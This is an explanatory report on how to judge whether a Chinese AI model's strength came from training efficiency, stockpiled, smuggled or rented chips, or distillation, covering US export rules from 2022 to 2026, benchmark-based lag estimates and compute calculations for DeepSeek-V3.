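# How to tell what made an AI model strong when its developer's access to chips is restricted

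## The five explanations and what separates them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that developers use to train large AI models. Chinese companies have still released models close to the best American ones, and five explanations could account for the strength of each. The developer may have trained more efficiently, used chips it bought before the rules tightened, held banned chips in secret, rented chips in another country, or trained on the outputs of a rival's model. Which explanation is right matters to governments because each points to a different weakness in the restrictions, except more efficient training, which points to none that a regulator could fix.

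The question drew wide public attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's chatbot went to the top of Apple's App Store charts, and shares in Nvidia, the American designer of the chips, fell sharply. DeepSeek said it had needed only about 2,000 Nvidia chips, while most leading companies used 16,000 or more. *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*, by Swanson and Tobin, sets out several of the rival explanations. The 2,000 chips were H800s, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy until late 2023, and by its founder's account DeepSeek already had at least 10,000 of the older A100s by 2021. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, thought that DeepSeek probably also had about 50,000 banned H100s, but the two reporters knew of no evidence that it had used smuggled chips. In ChinaTalk's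 *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from the same month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described Chinese companies renting chips from American cloud providers and building data centres in Malaysia. A few weeks later, Yuan (2025) noted in *Closing the Loopholes* that some sceptics suspected China's developers of reverse engineering existing models.

### Basic terms

Compute means the total amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they rate a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second. One chip working for one hour makes one GPU-hour. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the sum also needs the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves:

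physical compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × FLOP per second × utilisation

Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a thousand H100s running for thirty days yield about 10²⁴.

The H100, H800, H20 and H200 are Nvidia chips from the Hopper generation. The B200, B300 and GB300 are from the next generation, Blackwell. Analysts measure a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing speed. One B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, based on the speed ratings in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

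Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns from a huge body of general data. This usually takes more compute than any other stage. Post-training then shapes particular skills and behaviour, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which means they use only a fraction of their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token (a word or a piece of one). The weights used for a token are called active parameters, and R1 has 37 billion of them. Because the compute per token depends on the active parameters, a very large model can take fairly little compute to train.

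Distillation here means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this usage inaccurate, though common. In the stricter technique, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but customers of a closed model normally get only the finished text. The looser method still works with text alone. A developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains the student on them.

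### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the American rules. The first set came out on 7 October 2022, and the part on chips took effect two weeks later, according to the agency's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The chip rule barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China without a licence. But it covered only chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered the A800 and H800, which had slower links. Swanson and Tobin reported that Chinese companies bought many of these chips and could achieve practically the same results with them.

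BIS took about a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped link speed as a test and began to judge chips by total performance and performance per unit of area, which restricted the A800 and H800 from November. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so that Tencent, for example, could not avoid it by buying through a German subsidiary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from cloud providers, and expected them to fall back on their stockpiles. Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which has far less processing power than the H100 but memory well suited to running finished models.

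The December 2024 package dealt mainly with manufacturing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it restricted sales to China of more chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip. These measures affected China's ability to make its own AI chips but left the H20 on sale. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for every H20 sale to China for the "indefinite future", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025). About three months later, in the summer, BIS granted licences again, on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds.

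In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that a January 2026 rule put this into effect by having BIS review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. But in late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing itself then held up imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong.

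The latest change, in force since 19 November 2026, extends the controls to data centres outside China that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

| From | Nvidia chips a company in China could lawfully buy | Renting Nvidia chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 and H800, but no A100 or H100 | Open |
| November 2023 | H20, but no A800 or H800 | Open in practice; BIS now disputes part of this |
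| December 2024 | H20 | Open in practice, as before |
| April 2025 | H20 only with a licence, which BIS granted again from that summer | Open in practice, as before |
| January 2026 | H20 and H200, each with a licence | Open in practice, as before |
| November 2026 | No change in the rule, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | Licence needed above a size threshold |

### Which explanations were lawful

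Improving training efficiency has always been lawful. No chip rule has restricted better algorithms, cleaner data or faster software, whether a developer invents the methods or reads about them in a competitor's paper.

A stockpile, meaning chips bought before a rule banned their sale, was also lawful, and it stayed lawful to use after the ban. An H800 that reached a Chinese buyer in September 2023 counts as stockpile, but one shipped without a licence in January 2024 is contraband. Shipping an A100 or H100 to China without a licence has been illegal since October 2022. Hidden hardware includes contraband and any other chips that a developer uses in its own country without disclosing them. Secrecy alone doesn't prove an offence, since a company may have commercial reasons not to disclose a lawful purchase.

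The law is least clear on renting. In February 2025, Yuan described renting as legal, and the history supports that reading. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such access, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It instead warned that training models for Chinese companies on rented chips could be a sign of prohibited weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In November 2026, BIS said that its 2023 rule had always covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review sarcastically treats this as a retroactive ban. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts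 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new rule. For most of the period, then, a Chinese developer that rented abroad could reasonably believe that it was acting within the law as the government enforced it.

The chip export controls do not cover distillation. American companies call it unauthorised when a competitor does it, and their terms of service generally forbid it. Whether it is also illegal depends on other laws.

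### One formula for all five

It helps to put the explanations on a common scale. Effective compute is the amount of compute that a developer with standard methods, and no help from a rival's model, would have needed to train an equally capable model. It breaks down into three factors:

effective compute = physical compute × training efficiency × gain from a teacher's outputs

Stockpiled chips, hidden hardware and rented cloud computing are all sources of physical compute, so they add together, along with licensed purchases and Chinese-made chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. The other two explanations, distillation and better algorithms, multiply the effect of that total. Epoch AI uses a similar division but counts distillation as a form of efficiency. Separating them makes sense when investigating what made a model strong, because distillation, unlike a better algorithm, requires contact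 with another company's systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model performs as if its developer had used 10²⁶ FLOP, while the chips that outsiders know about could have supplied only 10²⁵, leaving a tenfold gap to explain. If good evidence puts the developer's efficiency at three times the standard and the gain from a teacher at two times, together they explain a factor of six and leave a residual of about 1.7. This residual might be undisclosed compute or an error in one of the estimates. An accusation of smuggling can therefore depend entirely on a guess about algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency was really five times the standard, the residual vanishes. If efficiency was only twice the standard and the teacher added nothing, the developer must have used five times the compute that anyone knew about.

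The factors multiply, so their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. In the first version of the example, efficiency accounts for 48 percent of the gap, the teacher for 30 percent and the residual for 22 percent.

The formula is crude, partly because the gain from a teacher varies with the task. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, Epoch AI found that the savings in pretraining compute were severalfold on one science test and several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Finding ways to train more efficiently also takes compute. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments and much less on the final training run, so a developer could run its experiments on smuggled or rented chips, discover a better recipe, and then train the released model on a modest, fully lawful cluster. The published figures for the final run would be true, but the contribution of the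 undisclosed chips would appear in the formula as efficiency.

### What a finished model can reveal

Of the three factors, physical compute can be estimated most directly from the model itself. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the active parameters and, given a figure for the amount of training data, multiply the two to estimate pretraining compute. The model's answers may also show signs that it learned from another model, and its architecture shows some of the methods behind its efficiency.

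A trained model carries almost no trace of who owned the chips or where they were. Training produces a file of numbers, and an H100 in Malaysia produces the same kind of file as an H100 in Shenzhen, whoever owns it. At most, a number format that only newer chips handle at full speed may hint at the generation of hardware, but a developer can convert the file afterwards. The model can therefore help to establish that a developer used more compute than it admitted, but evidence of whether the extra chips were old stock, smuggled or rented has to come from sales figures, shipping documents, leases and court files.

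Several of the five explanations can be true at once, though public argument tends to treat them as rivals. A company can have excellent engineers, a stock of H800s and a data centre lease in Malaysia, and still train on a competitor's outputs. Some explanations even support one another, since scarce chips give engineers a strong reason to save compute. It is therefore more useful to estimate how much of the gap each explanation covers. These estimates will usually be ranges, and they will differ between developers. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Feng) cites Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, as saying that Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

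A trace, in the table below, is something observable that one explanation would leave behind and that the others would leave less often.

| Explanation | Factor | Main trace | What it would imply for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | Training efficiency | Methods that other developers can reproduce, with similar savings | Chip controls buy less time than their designers hoped, and enforcement cannot change that |
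| Stockpile | Physical compute | Sales and purchases dated before a ban | The controls came too late; their effect should grow as the chips age |
| Hidden hardware | Physical compute | Diverted shipments, smuggling cases, more chips in use than lawful sales can account for | Stricter checks on buyers, resellers and shipping firms |
| Rented cloud | Physical compute | Leases, cloud contracts and data centres abroad with Chinese customers | Controls on remote use as well as on shipment |
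| Distillation | Gain from a teacher's outputs | Unusual bulk use in the teacher's account records; a student that resembles its teacher | Account checks and usage limits at AI companies; chip rules would miss it |

A remedy for one explanation does little about the others. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the research organisation RAND, told Swanson and Tobin that a faster ban on the H800 would have made DeepSeek's task harder, but that "you can't control what's already there". The remedies also work at different speeds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Feng that obstacles to distillation would slow some Chinese developers sooner, because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on rented computing would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, closing a route also tests how much a developer depended on it. A company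 that loses its rented chips and keeps releasing flagship models at the same pace probably had other sources. The test is slow because a model released after the route closes may have finished pretraining before then.

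## Measure how strong the model really is

The first step is to check how strong the model is, because exaggerated performance claims can send investigators looking for chips or copying that never existed. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, illustrates this risk. When the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026, Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, recent models from the American company Anthropic. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested it on cybersecurity investigations, suspected an "illegal distillation" of both. Two weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai may still have distilled American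 models, but matching the leaders of six months earlier needs much less explanation than matching the current ones.

### Independent and unpublished tests

Developers choose which benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) to report, so it is best to start with scores from testers that don't sell models. Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), publish detailed scores.

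The next check is to compare scores on public benchmarks with scores on unpublished or very recent ones. Public questions can end up in the training data, and a developer can train on large numbers of similar questions. Either would raise the score more than the underlying skill.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best DeepSeek model, V3.1, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 in general knowledge, scoring 89.0 percent against 89.8 on the MMLU-Pro test. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0 percent against 73.5. There is reason to look closely at how CAISI designs its tests, because the announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary, whose department also writes the chip rules, as saying that "American AI dominates".

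The design of its next DeepSeek evaluation holds up fairly well. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, in April 2026. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, ran the model on its own cloud servers, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test to rule out a faulty set-up. Two of the nine benchmarks were held out from the public. These were PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a restricted part of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Six of the nine are shown here, with scores in percent:

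| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics, public) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, restricted) | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |

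On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek itself said V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months. A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the two-month estimate is probably too low.

The eight-month estimate may overstate V4's lag, though. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, but tested two of them, hacking and puzzles, with only one benchmark each. V4 was weak on both, and together they made up two fifths of the total weight. A set with more mathematics and science would have produced a shorter lag. The choice of subjects depends on a judgement about what matters, so it isn't neutral even when made in advance.

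### Long tasks, effort and cost

Short questions can miss a weakness that appears when a model has to work alone for hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on both short and long tasks. The short test had 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. On this test, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months before it.

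The long test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders in cybersecurity even when it was new. UK AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from GLM-5.2's two results, and V4 Pro lagged further on the long test. UK AISI treats this test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

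These comparisons all depend on how much compute each model may use per task. Recent models have settings for reasoning effort, and a model usually scores higher when it reasons for longer, with no change in its training. A tester who compares one model at full effort with another at low effort would credit the first model's developer with training compute it never used. CAISI ran all four models in the table at their highest or near-highest settings and capped the tokens per task. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a short task and 100 million per run on the network.

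Models that use the same number of tokens can differ greatly in cost. At advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a roughly seventyfold difference. Someone worried about misuse might prefer to compare models at equal cost. For judging how a developer trained its model, it is better to compare at equal tokens and report the cost as well.

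Smaller testing choices also affect scores. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai recommended. CAISI also switched off the American models' outer safety filters for its capability tests, because blocked answers would have counted as failures. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance and thinks it slightly underrated them.

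### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. In October 2026, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure came from one public benchmark, LiveBench, where a new DeepSeek model scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Such a gap can't be converted into time or compute, because its size depends on how hard the test is. For example, V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on the mathematics test above but scored 34 points lower on PortBench.

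The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, but a model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should rise from 48 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI and only from 49 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

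The fitting procedure estimates all these numbers together by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. It can compare models that were never scored on the same test if other models link them. For example, if an old model and a middling one were scored on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one on a hard test, the middling model links the old and new ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so using the index to study either isn't circular.

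CAISI's scale uses a similar but simpler method. It works with individual questions and gives them all the same slope. A 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

A single score leaves out some of a model's abilities and depends on which tests it combines. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. The choice of tests also affects other indexes. When the company Artificial Analysis revised its index in autumn 2026, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests, according to Tom's Hardware's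 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Turning the gap into months

The lag is the time since the leading models first had the ability that the new model has now. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. For the best open-weight models since January 2026, most of them Chinese, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. Those two figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

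The way of counting probably explains much of the difference. New models come out at intervals, so there is seldom an older one with exactly the same score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to estimate the lag: count from the leading model that scored just above, count from the one just below, or fit a line through the leading models and find the date when it reaches the same score. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The lag is five months counting from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025 and scored 153.5, and eight months counting from GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scored 150.0. A fitted line rising 14 points a year gives roughly six months. The fitted line is the best choice for most purposes because it depends least on when one company released a model.

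Even then, the estimate is approximate. The 90 percent interval for K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, about nine months of progress at the usual pace. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all recent models alike and cancels out when they are compared, but a difference of a month or two between lag estimates still means little.

### What uneven skills can and cannot show

V4 Pro nearly matches the leading models in mathematics and science but is far behind them on unpublished programming tasks, puzzles and hacking. Distillation could produce this pattern, because a student model learns the skills its developer asked the teacher model about and may lack others. Training aimed at benchmarks would also produce it, because the model will do best on the kinds of question it was trained on. It is hard to tell the two apart from scores alone, and a developer can do both at once by asking a teacher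 model for answers to benchmark-style questions.

There are innocent explanations too. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than the index predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's did the reverse. Neither company was short of chips, and they had given priority to different skills. In the CAISI scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile as V4 Pro, including the steep drop from SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini may well have learned from OpenAI's larger models, so the likeness doesn't rule out distillation, but it does show that the pattern isn't limited to Chinese developers or to models that copy a rival.

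A more specific version of the argument is that a student will be weak at skills its teacher refuses to demonstrate. American companies block many requests for working attacks on software, so a student trained on their models' answers would see few examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for that model's weak results on cyber exploits. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the idea well. CAISI found it level with a model four months older in cybersecurity and one six months older overall, so it was relatively stronger in the supposedly blocked skill. V4 Pro was weak at translating programs and solving puzzles, which no safety filter blocks. Uneven scores prove little on their own, but they are a reason to examine the teacher's account records.

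### From months to compute

A lag reduces the compute that needs explaining because methods improve for everyone. If a leading company needed a certain amount of compute to reach some level last year, a developer with standard methods can reach the same level with less today. Let r be the factor by which the compute needed for a given level falls each year:

compute to explain = compute used for the older model of equal strength ÷ r^(lag in years)

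With r = 3 and a lag of six months, the divisor is the square root of 3, or about 1.7. If the older model took 10²⁶ FLOP, a standard developer would now need about 5.8 × 10²⁵. The saving compared with the current leader is even larger if the leading companies have since raised their compute.

For DeepSeek V4, the different measurements give these divisors at r = 3:

| Basis | Lag in months | Divisor |
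|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | About 2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek's own statement | 3 to 6 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 1.6 |
| UK AISI, long cyber task | More than 7 | More than 1.9 |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | 8 | 2.1 |

The two cyber results cover only one skill, and UK AISI warns against extending them to others. The divisor changes by a factor of 1.7 depending on whether DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks or CAISI's are used, and the older models used for comparison also differ. The yearly rate is even less certain than the lag. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, but the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, so the divisor for six months could be from 1 to 7.

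Corrections of this size can change the conclusion. In the invented example from the previous section, efficiency and a teacher together explained a factor of six in a tenfold gap. If the estimate of the compute needed came from an American model released six months earlier, the gap shrinks to 5.8-fold, and efficiency and the teacher explain all of it without any undisclosed compute. The correction applies only if the developer's efficiency is measured against the methods that were standard when its model was released. An efficiency figure measured against the older model already includes those six months of progress, so dividing by 1.7 as well would count them twice.

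## Estimate the compute the training run needed

Correcting for the lag gives the compute that a developer with standard methods would have needed. An investigator then has to compare this with the compute that the developer really used. For a model with published weights, one short formula gives a good first estimate for pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

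The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error depends on the numbers entering each layer and how it depends on the parameters, and each of these calculations adds two operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same three calculations, each a matrix multiplication, for each standard layer of V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 is built.

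### Long texts cost more than the rule allows

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. A fuller formula, which *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses for models without a mixture-of-experts design, adds a second term:

compute per token = 6 × (N − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length

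The embedding parameters form a look-up table that turns tokens into numbers and needs almost no arithmetic. Heads are the parallel units that carry out attention, and the sequence length is the number of tokens in each piece of training text. In that paper's example, a model with 7.5 billion parameters outside the table trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and attention adds 29 percent to the first term. At four times that length, attention would take more compute than everything else, and at a million tokens it would take about 37 times as much as everything else. The formula somewhat overstates the compute for attention because it also counts comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't need.

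V3 shows the effect on a real run. DeepSeek did the main pretraining on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, where attention matters little. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, put the compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, 13 percent above the 222 billion that the simple rule gives. DeepSeek then trained the model further on texts of 32,000 and later 128,000 tokens. From the published batch sizes, this context extension used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pretraining total, but each token took about five times as much chip time:

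| Stage | Tokens | H800 GPU-hours | GPU-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 2,664,000 | 180,000 |
| Context extension | About 0.126 trillion | 119,000 | About 950,000 |
| Post-training | – | 5,000 | – |

### DeepSeek-V3, worked in full

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. The rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

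The 2.664 million GPU-hours allow a check. Dividing the compute by the number of seconds in those hours gives the speed that each chip must have reached:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10¹² FLOP per second

An H800 has a theoretical speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format BF16, so the implied utilisation is 35 percent. With the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used, the run would have taken 54 days, which fits the company's statement that pretraining took less than two months.

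Zhao and colleagues later published a measurement from the same kind of run. On 2,048 chips, DeepSeek processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which is also the pace needed to process 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days. They reported 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 39 percent. These figures are higher than in the calculation above because they include attention; the chips ran at the same speed. Utilisation rose to 44 percent when they also counted the unneeded comparisons with later tokens. Two utilisation figures can therefore differ by a quarter on the same hardware and software.

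Calculating compute from the model's dimensions provides another check. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate that training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for all stages of training.

### What the check can and cannot prove

DeepSeek's account is physically plausible, because the model size, amount of data, number of chips and training time imply a speed that good engineers can reach. The account would have failed this test if DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 GPU-hours for the same run, since each chip would have needed 185 percent of its maximum BF16 speed. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the theoretical maximum speed, but even then the chips would have had to run at over 90 percent of their limit for the whole period.

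The reported figures can be consistent with each other and still be false. Outsiders can verify the parameter count, but the token count and GPU-hours come from DeepSeek alone. If a company halved both of those figures in its report, the implied speed per chip would stay the same, the check would still come out at 35 percent, and outsiders would overestimate the company's efficiency.

The check also can't show which chips DeepSeek used. The lawful H800 has the same theoretical speed as the banned H100, so 343 trillion FLOP per second is equally consistent with both. DeepSeek's engineering is weak evidence that it used H800s. The company limited each token to experts (the separate blocks of weights in a mixture-of-experts model) on at most four servers, to reduce traffic between them. This suits the H800's slower links, though a developer with H100s could have done it too.

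The reported total appears not to be a full record of the time the cluster was busy. It is exactly 14.8 times the rounded figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have multiplied a steady rate by the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Such a total would leave out time lost to failures and restarts. DeepSeek said that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of V3, so the loss may have been small. Such losses aren't always small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21 percent in steady running for a model trained on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18 percent once the slow periods after restarts are included.

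Guessing the utilisation can also throw the estimate off considerably. An analyst who knew Beam's GPU-hours and assumed 40 percent utilisation would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 2.2.

### What the final run leaves out

Developers also use compute to test designs, generate training data and start runs they later abandon. DeepSeek stated that its GPU-hours for V3 excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which are test runs that change one feature at a time to measure its effect. Its report describes several of these experiments in enough detail to estimate their size. They compare twelve models in pairs, six with about 16 billion total parameters each and six with about 230 billion each, all trained on between 0.5 and 1.3 trillion tokens. If all twelve were separate runs, the 6ND rule gives a combined total of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining.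 DeepSeek also mentions a smaller test in which training broke down. Companies publish only some of their experiments, so the real total was probably much higher.

Developers still report compute this way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 H200 GPU-hours for a model built for Indian languages, but states that this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations, experimental branches and the use of models to translate training text. Most of those hours went to continued pretraining, which starts from an existing model, so the figure also omits the compute used to train that earlier model.

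Reinforcement learning needs its own estimate because the 6ND rule doesn't fit it well. The model first writes many answers, and training then adjusts the weights. Writing a token takes only the forward calculation, about 2 × N, but it uses a much smaller share of the chip's speed than training does. GPU-hours are therefore a better measure than a token count. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 258,048 H800 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which is equivalent to 512 chips running for three weeks. Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, also takes compute, which is easy to overlook because another model generates the text.

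Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for Epoch AI how much of developers' research and development (R&D) spending on compute went to final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed this spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's spending with the cost of training the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, since developers spend the money before a release. To convert a model's FLOP into dollars, they assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

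| Company | R&D compute spending in the year studied | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Total R&D spending on compute was roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs, but the share each company spent on final runs is uncertain. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, which Denain and Wu call a lower bound because they couldn't remove Hailuo's research costs from the total. Z.ai's spending figure covers mainly rented computing and omits hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent.

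These are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long final run, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending. A company behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because it can learn from what others have tried. MiniMax's share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

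### The "$5.6 million" model

DeepSeek's report puts the cost of V3's final training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes the cost of research and of buying chips. It is what another company would have paid to rent H800s for the same run if it had already known exactly what to do. In early 2025 many people mistook it for the full cost of matching the leading American companies.

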